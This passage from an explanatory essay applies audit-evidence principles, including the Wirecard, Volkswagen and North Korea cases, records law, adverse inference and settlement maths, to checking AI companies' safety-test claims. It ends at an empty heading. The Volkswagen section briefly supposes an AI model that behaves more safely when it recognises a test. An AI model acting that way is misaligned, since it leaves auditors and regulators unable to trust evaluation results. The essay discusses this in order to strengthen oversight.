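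- Original documents are more reliable than copies or digital conversions, which depend on the controls over converting and storing them.
- Information that the company produced, or received electronically from outside, is more reliable when the company's controls over it are effective.

The word "knowledgeable" is important in the rule on independent sources. A customer of the AI company is independent and can say when a model became available, but knows nothing about the earlier tests. An outside laboratory that ran some of those tests would know what it tested and when.

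Under AS 1105, a larger amount of the same type of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. For example, ten emails from one team that mention a completed test may all be based on one person's belief that somebody had run it. GAO likewise asks whether corroborating evidence comes from several sources and types and is independent of the other evidence.

### The Danish tax experiment

An experiment with Danish taxpayers gives some idea of how much difference an independent source makes. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly selected half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

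Danish employers and banks report much of people's income, such as wages and interest, directly to the tax authority, which can compare these reports with tax returns. For other income, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings, the authority relies mostly on what the taxpayer reports.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The earlier working paper of the same title, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37% respectively. Since third parties reported 95% of all income, these figures imply an overall rate of only about 2%. An official who saw only this average might conclude that Danes are honest, and would miss the small category of income where evasion was common.

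Wages differ from a plumber's earnings in more ways than who reports them, and the experiment did not randomly assign which income third parties would report, so the gap between the two rates is weaker evidence about the effect of third-party reporting than it first appears. But the randomised part of the study supports the same explanation. Kleven and colleagues found that earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion left to deter.

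The true rates may also be higher, since the auditors could count only the evasion they found. Cash payments that neither side wrote down are especially easy to miss.

The 37% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI companies, whose incentives and penalties are different. It seems likely that they too would be more careful with a statement when someone else has already sent the auditor the facts. But few outsiders send regulators independent reports of an AI company's internal tests.

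### Wirecard's bank balances

Wirecard was a German payments company in the country's main stock index. Its records showed about €1.9 billion in trust accounts at Asian banks, roughly a quarter of its total assets. A trustee supposedly held the money, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The audit firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years.

A bank balance should be one of the easiest claims to check, because the bank has its own record. The auditor can write to the bank and ask for a direct reply, a procedure called confirmation. But the Financial Times reported in 2020 that for more than three years EY did not request account information from the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard.

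In October 2019, after the newspaper published allegations of false accounting, Wirecard hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the cash balances or much of the income supposedly behind them. In June, while EY was auditing the 2019 accounts, the two Philippine banks named in the documents said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later.

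The screenshots looked like outside evidence because they had a bank's name on them, but their reliability depended on the auditee and a trustee it had chosen, who had supplied them. EY said the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world and aimed to deceive. That may explain why the documents were convincing, but EY could have avoided relying on them by asking the Singapore bank directly.

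An amendment to the US auditing standard AS 1105 deals more explicitly with electronic information that a company received from someone else and then gave to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received and stored it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should prevent this. The amendment applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB (2025).

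Even if US rules had applied to Wirecard, the amendment might not have been enough. If a trustee forges a bank statement and the company passes it on unchanged, testing whether the company altered it will find nothing. The auditor would have to notice that the document came from the trustee rather than the bank. An AI company could create a similar problem by forwarding an outside evaluator's test report to its auditor. Asking the evaluator to send the report directly to the auditor would take very little effort.

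### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official US emissions tests, and the recorded results were genuine measurements, but the cars produced far more pollution on the road than in the tests.

In the US, car manufacturers test their own new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed driving pattern, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of the tests. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced their effect in normal driving.

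Researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except when climbing hills.

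Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all increase emissions, so the high readings did not prove that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, but the BMW's results made this explanation harder to believe. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update in late 2014, but Californian regulators retested them and still found high emissions. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests.

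Neither checking the laboratory records against the laboratory tests nor repeating the tests exactly would have revealed anything. Repeating a test, which auditors call reperformance, normally provides good evidence because the auditors obtain the result themselves. But the EPA needed to measure the same cars under conditions that the manufacturer had not prepared for. The same problem would arise with an AI model that behaved more safely when it recognised a test. An auditor who re-ran the developer's tests would get the same reassuring results, even if everyone had recorded them honestly.

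### Resolving differences

By this stage an auditor will usually have some evidence that conflicts with other evidence. PCAOB rules require the auditor to do whatever work is needed to resolve an inconsistency between two sources, and to consider whether it affects other parts of the audit.

Many differences have an innocent explanation. The AI company's log might date a test to 12 March, although the model was released on 11 March. If the log uses universal time and the announcement uses California time, a test that ended at 2 a.m. on the 12th in the log ended at 7 p.m. on the 11th in California, an hour before an 8 p.m. release. The auditor should confirm the log's time zone from the system settings rather than assume this explanation is correct.

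If the auditor cannot resolve the difference, GAO's guide allows them to conclude that the data are sufficiently reliable for the audit's purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. The last conclusion is appropriate when, for example, the auditor has limited access to the source or someone has deleted the original files. It is more accurate than calling the data reliable just because nobody has proved them wrong.

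### North Korea's plutonium declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' civilian nuclear programmes, faced a difference of this kind in North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the country declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea said that this plutonium came from damaged fuel rods and that it had separated plutonium in only one operation, in 1990.

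The inspectors had to check whether the declaration was accurate and complete, using records that North Korea had written about its own reactor. They also took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left from separating it.

These materials contain evidence of their own history. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. A laboratory can also estimate when the plutonium was separated, because one isotope, plutonium-241, gradually turns into the element americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate.

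The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the plutonium in the samples matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste, and that the results were not consistent with only one operation. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, is more definite, writing that the analyses showed several operations, which implied that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

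The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had left undeclared. The IAEA told North Korea that the amount could be grams or kilograms, and a few kilograms are enough for a weapon. Other waste might have shown the amount. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like nuclear waste stores, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage.

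Inspectors briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992 and saw what appeared to be a one-storey building. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. The IAEA asked to return and take samples, but North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from another country. The agency replied that it could not ignore that information because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. This was a strong answer because the doubt did not depend on trusting American intelligence.

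In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access to both sites and to further records. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found that North Korea was breaking its inspection agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The board based its finding of non-compliance on the refusal of access, so it did not have to establish how much plutonium was missing from the declaration.

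The IAEA had another chance to check the reactor's history in 1994, when North Korea replaced the fuel. North Korea claimed that the fuel being removed was the reactor's first load. If it was a later load, an earlier one might have provided undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to select some of the rods and keep them secure so that it could measure them later. IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) reports that North Korea removed the fuel without allowing this. The agency concluded that the lost evidence could not be recovered.

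The inspectors discovered the problem because the declared activity had changed physical material in ways that were difficult to fake. Skipping a safety test leaves no similar trace in an AI model, so an AI company's auditor would depend much more on logs and witnesses. Even physical evidence was not enough to settle the North Korean case. Thirty years after the first declaration, the IAEA still could not verify that the country's declarations were correct and complete (IAEA, 2022).

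## What to do when records are missing or withheld

An auditor can discover that a record is missing without knowing whether it ever existed. Suppose the AI company in the earlier example has dated test results for eight of its nine new models and nothing for the ninth. Its staff may have skipped the test, run it without saving the result, or saved a result they do not want to show. What happens next depends on what the law allows the auditor to demand and which side loses if the result never appears.

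### Powers to get the records

The mildest tool is a law that requires the auditee, before any audit begins, to create and keep certain records. US taxpayers must keep books and records that support their income, deductions and credits, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Trade or Business Expenses Under IRC § 162 and Related Sections* (2015) explains. The Fair Labor Standards Act likewise requires employers to keep records of wages and hours. Without such a duty, stronger powers may achieve little, because the auditee cannot hand over test results it did not save.

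When records are missing or withheld during an audit, the auditor usually asks for them, and a private auditor can do little more. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the work where the law allows. This warns readers of the report but does not make the company hand over the records.

A government body can often issue a subpoena or summons, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. California has sent subpoenas to OpenAI, and the EU can demand information from AI developers. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that the Internal Revenue Service does not need probable cause to believe that a taxpayer broke the law. The agency must, however, have a legitimate purpose, ask for relevant material that it does not already have, and follow its own procedures. In *United States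 v. Morton Salt* (1950), the court compared a regulator to a grand jury, which may investigate merely to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. These standards suit audits, which often begin without suspicion.

If a taxpayer ignores a summons, the IRS has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who then disobeys the court can be fined or jailed for contempt. A party to a civil lawsuit can also ask a judge to order disclosure, but must certify that it first tried in good faith to get the material without the court's help, according to Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 37*. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 37* lists penalties for disobeying the order, including treating disputed facts as established, excluding the disobedient party's evidence and dismissing its case. These powers make it fairly risky to withhold a document that clearly exists, but they help less when the party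 denies that the document exists.

Officials with a right of entry can inspect the site themselves. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation at that workplace if they chose it under a neutral plan. Some closely regulated businesses, such as mines, have to admit inspectors without a warrant.

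Obstruction can also be an offence in itself. In 2006, EU competition inspectors sealed a room of documents overnight at the offices of the German energy company E.ON and found the seal damaged the next morning. E.ON denied that anyone had opened the door. The European Commission fined the company €38 million, and the EU courts upheld the fine although the Commission had not shown that anyone removed a document. The IAEA likewise based its finding against North Korea on the refusal of access.

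US federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress passed this law in 2002, after staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm under an older law, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not properly required a finding that the firm knew it was acting wrongly. Severe penalties for obstruction usually require proof of intent, and the missing documents may have been the best evidence of it.

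### Privilege, trade secrets and overbroad requests

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the IRS demanded questionnaires that a drug company's lawyers had sent to its managers about payments to foreign officials. The US Supreme Court held that the questionnaires were privileged, but the IRS could still ask the managers about the payments.

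If the AI company's lawyers interviewed engineers about the ninth model, the lawyers' notes would probably be privileged, but the test log would not be, because engineers made it as part of their ordinary work. Sending the log to a lawyer later would not make it privileged. The boundary is less clear for internal compliance investigations. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root could withhold records of an internal fraud investigation because obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes, even though government rules also required the firm to have a compliance programme.

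An opponent cannot easily check a claim of privilege without reading the document. US courts usually make the party list each withheld document with its date, author and recipients, and a judge can read disputed documents in private. The list itself can be useful evidence. If it includes a message about the ninth model's test, and the message is dated three weeks after the release, the auditor learns that someone was writing about the test at that point, even without reading the message.

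Trade secrecy is a weaker ground for refusal. US courts generally restrict who can see a trade secret and what they can do with it, and federal officials who disclose one without authority commit a crime. A developer may have a better reason to refuse to hand over a description of how to defeat its safeguards, because a leak could harm other people. Officials could inspect such material on the company's premises without taking a copy.

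The *Morton Salt* decision also requires demands to be reasonably relevant and not too indefinite. A demand for "all documents concerning safety" from an AI company might cover most of its engineering messages. The company could ask a court to narrow it, or send several million pages and leave the auditor to search them. A demand for the raw outputs, run times and approval emails for nine named models would be harder to resist. But the auditor has to know which models exist to write such a precise demand, so the company's own inventory may limit even a formal legal power.

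### Tax deductions and the Cohan rule

If these powers fail and the evidence is insufficient, the burden of proof determines which side loses. In US tax cases, the taxpayer generally bears it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reviewed 99 court cases about business expenses from the year ending in May 2015, 74 of which involved proof of the expenses. The IRS won 57 of the 99 outright, taxpayers won 11, and 31 had mixed results. Most tax disputes never reach a court, so these figures do not describe audits in general.

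US courts have sometimes softened the rule by accepting estimates. George M. Cohan, a Broadway actor and producer, spent heavily on travel and on entertaining actors, employees and critics, but kept no account of it. He estimated the total at $55,000 over two and a half years. The tax board accepted that he had spent a lot, but allowed no deduction because it could not tell how much. In *Cohan v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1930), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, told the board to approximate the amount as closely as it could. The court allowed the board to resolve doubts heavily against Cohan because the inexactness was his own doing.

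Taxpayers who rely on the Cohan rule therefore tend to recover only part of what they claim. In *Elkin v. Commissioner*, the U.S. Tax Court allowed $6,356, or about 42%, of the $15,250 that a taxpayer claimed on the basis of cashed cheques.

Cohan did much worse on another issue in the same case. He disputed the accounting year that the board had used and called his bookkeeper to testify, but he never produced the books, despite ample opportunity. The board excluded the testimony. The Second Circuit agreed and assumed that the books followed the accounting year he had been required to adopt. The court was willing to estimate where no records had existed, but would not do so when Cohan withheld records he had.

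Congress later removed the Cohan rule for expenses that are especially easy to exaggerate. Section 274(d) of the tax code requires proof of the amount, time, place and business purpose of travel, and has similar requirements for gifts and property such as cars. The section also covered entertainment until Congress abolished most entertainment deductions, starting in 2018. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.274–5T* (2011) states that the taxpayer's unsupported testimony and a court's approximations are not enough. The Tax Adviser points out that Cohan would lose under this rule.

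The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes a case that shows how strictly courts apply the record-keeping rules for travel deductions. A cable television salesman drove his own car to customers and wrote its odometer readings in a calendar at the start and end of each month. The Tax Court allowed him no deduction for the travel because his records, though made at the time, did not show the date, distance and purpose of each business trip.

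The tax code also rewards good records. The burden of proof on a factual issue can move to the IRS if the taxpayer presents credible evidence, has kept the required records, has met the substantiation rules and has cooperated with reasonable requests. An AI law could similarly give a developer that kept complete, dated test logs the benefit of the doubt when one entry was unclear. A developer without logs would have to prove its claim another way.

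### Wage claims and Mt. Clemens Pottery

In a wage case, the worker makes the claim but the employer has the records. The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company in Michigan employed about 1,200 people, who recorded their arrival and departure on time clocks. The company rounded their times to the quarter hour in its own favour. An employee who clocked in at 6:46 a.m., out at 12:14 p.m., in again at 12:46 and out at 4:14 was credited with eight hours, although the clocks recorded eight hours and 56 minutes.

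Seven employees and their union sued. An appeals court rejected their claim, partly because they had offered only an estimated average of the extra time. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946), the justices ruled that this standard of proof was too strict when the employer had not kept proper records. They replaced it with the following steps:

- The employee must prove that he or she did work without proper pay, and give enough evidence to show its amount "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
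- The employer can then show exactly how much work the employee did, or show that the inference is unreasonable.
- If the employer does neither, the court can award an approximate amount.

Suppose a warehouse pays a worker $20 an hour and its payroll shows her working 40 hours every week. The warehouse has no record of when she left each day. She testifies that her manager had her unload deliveries for about 45 minutes after each shift, five days a week, for 48 weeks, and two colleagues confirm this. Overtime pay is one and a half times the normal rate, or $30 an hour.

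5 × 0.75 hours × 48 weeks = 180 hours

180 hours × $30 = $5,400

If the warehouse has no evidence, the court can award $5,400, and US law allows an equal amount in additional damages. If the warehouse finds delivery receipts showing that unloading took only 30 minutes a day, the award falls to $3,600 for 120 hours. Under the appeals court's approach, the worker might have received nothing because she could not prove her exact hours. The employer would then have gained from failing to keep records, which the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to avoid. The Court applied its rule even to employers who honestly misunderstood which activities counted as work.

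The court counted the pottery workers' necessary walking and preparation as work, but not all the time between clock punches, because employees could arrive at different times and chat on the way to their benches. In 1947 Congress passed a law that relieved employers of paying for most such walking time, but the rule on missing records survived.

The US Supreme Court used this approach again in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Tyson had not recorded how long workers at an Iowa pork plant spent putting on and removing protective gear, so the workers relied on average times an expert calculated from 744 video observations. The court upheld their award of about $2.9 million. Labor officials can use similar methods when payroll records are false. The Justice Department describes a case in which a court accepted an official's calculation of unpaid wages for 28 employees, which was based partly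 on normal fluctuations in the employer's business.

Cohan and Mt. Clemens mainly help when the amount is unknown. The tax board accepted that Cohan had spent something, and a worker has to show that she did some unpaid work before a court will estimate the hours. With the AI company's ninth model, the dispute is about whether the test happened. An estimate from the other eight models would help little, because a company could easily test eight and skip one.

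The Mt. Clemens rule also relied on the employer's existing legal duty to keep records. An AI law that required companies to keep dated test results could also provide that an undocumented test does not count towards compliance. Such a rule would be closer to section 274(d) than to Mt. Clemens. It would also affect negotiations, because a company that expects to lose if the evidence is unclear has more reason to settle.

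### Adverse inference

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep or produce it. The classic example is *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones, and the goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence. The boy refused and got back only the empty setting.

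When the boy sued, nobody could tell the court how good the stones were. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the stones, it should presume the strongest case against him and value them as the finest that would fit the setting. The boy had already proved the wrong, and as in Mt. Clemens, only the amount of damages was in doubt.

There are two arguments for adverse inferences. One is about probability, since people are more likely to hide evidence that hurts them. The other is about fairness between the parties. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone* quotes an older decision that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". The fairness argument applies even if the lost file was probably harmless, because the opponent did nothing to cause the loss.

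US federal courts used to disagree about whether careless loss was enough. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has settled the matter for electronic records. A court has to answer these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one?
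2. Did it lose the information by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace?
4. If so, did the loss harm the other side? The court can then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information in the lawsuit? Only then can the court presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case, or give judgment against the party.

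The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) shows how hard the intent requirement is to meet. Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for excessive force during his arrest. An officer testified that he had used his taser on Hoffer twice and that each use created a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer wanted the judge to tell the jury that it could assume the video would have hurt the officers' case.

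The judge refused, because it was unclear whether the first video had ever existed and too little evidence showed that anyone had destroyed it to keep it from Hoffer. The jury found for the officers. The Second Circuit upheld the decision and ruled that losing electronic information negligently, or even knowingly, is not enough without an intent to keep it from the other party. Hoffer only had to show that this intent was more likely than not, but even that is hard to prove. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that careless loss does not make it more likely that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it.

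Courts can still order lesser remedies. In *Borum v. Brentwood Village, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019), an employee of One DC, an organisation that was one of the plaintiffs, deleted relevant electronic records after the lawsuit began. The judge did not find the necessary intent and refused to dismiss One DC's claims, but awarded the defendants some fees and costs. Sidley's *Convergent Distributors of Texas LLC v. Alexander Capital LP* reports a 2023 ruling that even gross negligence would not justify an adverse inference.

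The Second Circuit left its older rule in place for evidence that is not electronic. In New York, a party may therefore face an adverse inference for carelessly losing a paper notebook, but not for carelessly deleting a test log. Nearly all of a frontier developer's records are electronic. A developer that routinely deleted logs before it expected a lawsuit might not breach Rule 37(e), because the rule "does not create a new duty to preserve evidence", according to a court decision quoted in *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016).

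But Rule 37(e) governs lawsuits in federal courts, and a legislature can choose a different rule for audits. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, but the injured person does not have to prove that the failure was intentional. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

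### When withholding pays

A simple calculation shows why penalties for withholding records matter so much. Suppose a company deciding whether to make a false claim cares only about the expected gain and cost. Let *p* be the probability of an audit, *d* the chance that the auditor detects the violation from the records, *F* the penalty for the violation, and *W* the penalty for withholding records. Assume that withholding hides the violation completely.

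If the company plans to produce its records, the false claim has an expected cost of *p* × *d* × *F*. If it plans to withhold them, the expected cost is *p* × *W*. It will choose the cheaper option, so the expected cost of a false claim is:

*p* × min(*d* × *F*, *W*)

The law deters the false claim only if this cost is greater than the gain. Suppose an audit is certain (*p* = 1), the auditor has an even chance of detecting the violation (*d* = 0.5), and, in say, millions of dollars, *F* is 10, *W* is 0.5 and the gain is 2. A company that had to produce its records would expect to pay 0.5 × 10 = 5 and lose 3 overall, so it would not make the claim. A company that could withhold them would pay only 0.5 and come out 1.5 ahead.

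Increasing the penalty for the violation to 100 or using a more skilful auditor would not help, because the company would still withhold the records and pay 0.5. An adverse inference would help if it were likely enough. Let *q* be the chance that a court infers the violation from the missing records and imposes *F* as well as *W*. If an audit is certain, withholding then costs the company *W* + *q* × *F* on average.

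| Situation | Cost of producing records | Cost of withholding records | Does a false claim worth 2 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| *F* rises to 100 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| *W* rises to 3 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 10% chance of adverse inference | 5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 30% chance of adverse inference | 5 | 3.5 | No |

In this example, *q* has to exceed 15% to deter the claim, and 45% before a company that has already broken the rules would rather produce its records than withhold them. A court that requires proof of intent will draw the inference less often, so *W* has to be higher. Outside evidence can have the same effect as an adverse inference, because it leaves some chance of detection even when the company produces no records.

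The audit also has to be likely. If *p* were only 0.25, the expected loss from a false claim would be at most 1.25, even if the company produced everything, and raising *W* alone would not deter the company.

EU competition law has a similar gap. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules, but only up to 1% for obstructing an inspection or giving incorrect information. If both fines were set at the maximum and a violation had an even chance of being detected, obstruction would cost a company 1% of turnover, while cooperation would cost an expected 5%. The Commission can reduce this gap by adding daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies, which could reach about 5% of annual turnover over a full year.

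Real companies also care about their reputation, and the employees who would have to destroy the records may fear prison. These deterrents, which the formula leaves out, may explain why many companies cooperate even when the fine for withholding is small. The formula also covers only dishonest companies, although an honest company that loses its records could face the same penalty.

### Innocent loss, small firms and self-incrimination

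Under the Code of Federal Regulations, US taxpayers who lose records through no fault of their own, such as in a fire or flood, can reconstruct their expenses from other evidence. The test in the U.S. Tax Court's *Gizzi v. Commissioner* is whether the taxpayer once had adequate records and lost them through a casualty beyond his control. Gizzi had lost his expense vouchers after leaving home because of marital trouble, and the court did not accept this as beyond his control. In a later case, the court let a Mr. Prouse reconstruct his expenses, partly from a diary, because he had taken sensible steps to protect the portfolio that disappeared.

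An AI company could pass a similar test if backups or system messages showed that the ninth model's results had once existed. If it could not, the auditor might be justified in finding the claim unsupported, without accusing the company of lying. To find the claim false, the auditor would need evidence that the model was not tested or was tested too late. The two findings could carry different penalties, but if a finding of "unsupported" carried none, a company with a bad result would have a good reason to lose the record.

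Small firms have a stronger objection, because keeping detailed records can take a large share of their time. They may also struggle to defend themselves. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's cases, taxpayers without a lawyer won at least partly 38% of the time, compared with about 49% for those with one. Their successes came mostly from being able to provide records. Some may have represented themselves because their case was too weak for a lawyer to take, which could also explain the difference.

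Tax rules reduce the work of keeping records by accepting samples. The regulation gives the example of an interior decorator who records her car use during the first week of every month and finds that 75% is for business. She can use this figure for the whole year if her invoices show that business continued at the same rate. A salesman who records only the week in which he makes all his deliveries cannot do the same, because that week is unrepresentative. Sampling would suit an AI company's routine system checks better than its model releases, where a single omission could matter. Frontier developers are also large, and a law could exempt smaller firms from the most detailed duties.

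The US Supreme Court has long held that corporations cannot use the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to withhold documents. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it ruled that an employee who holds a company's records cannot refuse to produce them, even if they would incriminate him. Under *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), individuals also have limited protection for records that a regulatory law requires them to keep.

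An engineer can still refuse to say whether she skipped the ninth model's test if the answer could expose her to prosecution. But in a civil case, a court may be able to draw an adverse inference from her silence. EU competition law treats companies differently. Under the EU court's 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the Commission cannot force a company to admit that it broke the rules, but it can require the company to hand over existing documents that prove it did.

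## Negotiating the finding and narrowing the claim

Few audit disputes reach a judge. The auditor drafts a finding, and the auditee responds, often with records it had not produced before. The two may then negotiate a sum of money or the wording of a claim. Both sides consider what would happen in court, so the burden of proof affects many disputes that never reach one.

### From draft finding to appeal

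Under US government auditing standards, auditors ask the officials they audited to comment on a draft report. If the comments contain convincing new evidence, the auditors change their findings. If the auditors still disagree with the comments, they explain why in the report.

The AI company in the earlier example had dated test results for eight of its nine new models, so the draft would list its claim about "every new model" as unsupported. The company might respond with a backup file showing that the ninth test finished two days before the release. The auditor would check the file and, if it was genuine, find the claim supported. But if the file showed that the test finished three weeks after the release, the finding would change from unsupported to false. The company could then narrow its claim, replacing it with a smaller or more qualified one that the evidence supports, such as "we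 tested eight of our nine new models before release".

The IRS follows a more formal sequence, which McDermott Will & Emery (2021) set out. After an audit letter and a first interview, the examiner requests documents in writing, contacts third parties, visits the site if necessary, and proposes changes to the tax bill. A taxpayer who disagrees gets a "30-day letter". Ayar Law's *IRS Letter 525* explains that the taxpayer can close the audit by signing an agreement, giving up the right to appeal those changes, or ask within 30 days for a review by the IRS Independent Office of Appeals. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, if the taxpayer does not reply, the IRS may send a notice of deficiency, which gives the taxpayer 90 days to petition the Tax Court.

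Suppose a small company deducted $200,000 in consulting fees, which saved it $42,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. The examiner sees no contracts and proposes to disallow the whole deduction. The company finds contracts and invoices for $120,000 of the fees, and the examiner accepts them and reduces the proposed bill to 21% of the other $80,000, or $16,800. The company appeals. The $80,000 went to the owner's brother, who says he gave advice by telephone, but nobody took notes, so no further record is likely to show whether the money was a fee or a gift.

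In guidance for audits of large businesses, the IRS (2016) lets examination managers resolve an issue by applying the law to the facts, but only Appeals can settle a case based on uncertainty about the outcome in court. Appeals offices are separate from the office that proposed the bill, and IRS policy is for examiners to develop the facts fully before an appeal. If a taxpayer brings new records to Appeals, the officer generally sends them back to the examiner for comment. Otherwise, taxpayers could save their best records for the official who can compromise.

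### Hazards of litigation

An appeals officer may take into account the hazards of litigation, meaning uncertainty about how a court would interpret the law and which facts it would accept. The IRS's *Reaching Settlement and Securing an Appeals Agreement Form* (2020), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, defines a fair resolution as the probable result in court, issue by issue. When that result is substantially uncertain, the two sides make concessions that reflect the relative strength of their positions.

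If the officer thought the government had a 60% chance of winning on the brother's fees, the company might pay 60% of $16,800, or $10,080. A court probably wouldn't reach this result, because it would find that the payments either were or weren't for advice. The manual calls such an agreement a split-issue settlement and rules it out when the same issue affects tax years the settlement doesn't cover. If the brother were still giving advice by telephone, the company and the IRS would need an answer for next year too. Where a court could estimate the amount, as under the Cohan rule, the officer can negotiate the estimate instead.

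The manual also limits the bargaining. Officers may not trade a penalty for a concession on something else. They may not offer or demand a concession just to avoid the trouble and cost of continuing, which the manual calls nuisance value. They also may not try to get the largest possible bill out of every case.

All of this depends on the officer's ability to predict what a court would do. In *Judging Litigation Hazards without Seeing or Following Litigation* (Procedurally Taxing), a former IRS lawyer wonders how officers do this with little or no knowledge of litigation. Appeals officers in the lawyer's old office in Richmond used to attend court sessions and watch how judges treated the parties.

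### The bargaining range

Suppose the government demands $10 million, both sides think the government has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $0.5 million. Assume that the court would award the full amount or nothing and that both sides care only about the average result.

At trial, the government can expect to win 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = $5.5 million, so it should refuse any lower offer. The company can expect to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 = $6.5 million, so it should refuse to pay more than that. Any settlement between the two figures leaves both sides better off than a trial. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of a government win.

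| Government's chance of winning | Least the government should accept | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 60% | $5.5 million | $6.5 million |
| 80% | $7.5 million | $8.5 million |

The burden of proof can move a case from one row to another. If the records are too poor to show what happened, the government might have an 80% chance of winning when the company has to prove its case, but only a 30% chance when the government does. That difference would lower the settlement by $5 million on the same facts. A US tax rule shifts the burden to the government when the taxpayer has kept good records, but it would rarely apply to a dispute this large because, according to the IRS manual, it excludes companies with a net worth above $7 million.

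The two sides may also disagree about the government's chance of winning. If the government puts it at 80% and the company at 40%, the government wants at least $7.5 million and the company will pay at most $4.5 million. A settlement is possible only if the government's estimate exceeds the company's by no more than the combined trial costs divided by the sum in dispute, which here is ten percentage points. New records can help by bringing the estimates closer together.

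But the auditee may know about records that the auditor has not seen. Suppose the company has a damaging email that would raise the government's chance of winning to 95% if it came out at trial. The company should then expect to lose $10 million, including its costs, so settling at $6 million before anyone asks for the email would save it $4 million. An auditor who starts bargaining too early may therefore give a discount for uncertainty that only the auditor has.

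### Medicare's 68% offer to hospitals

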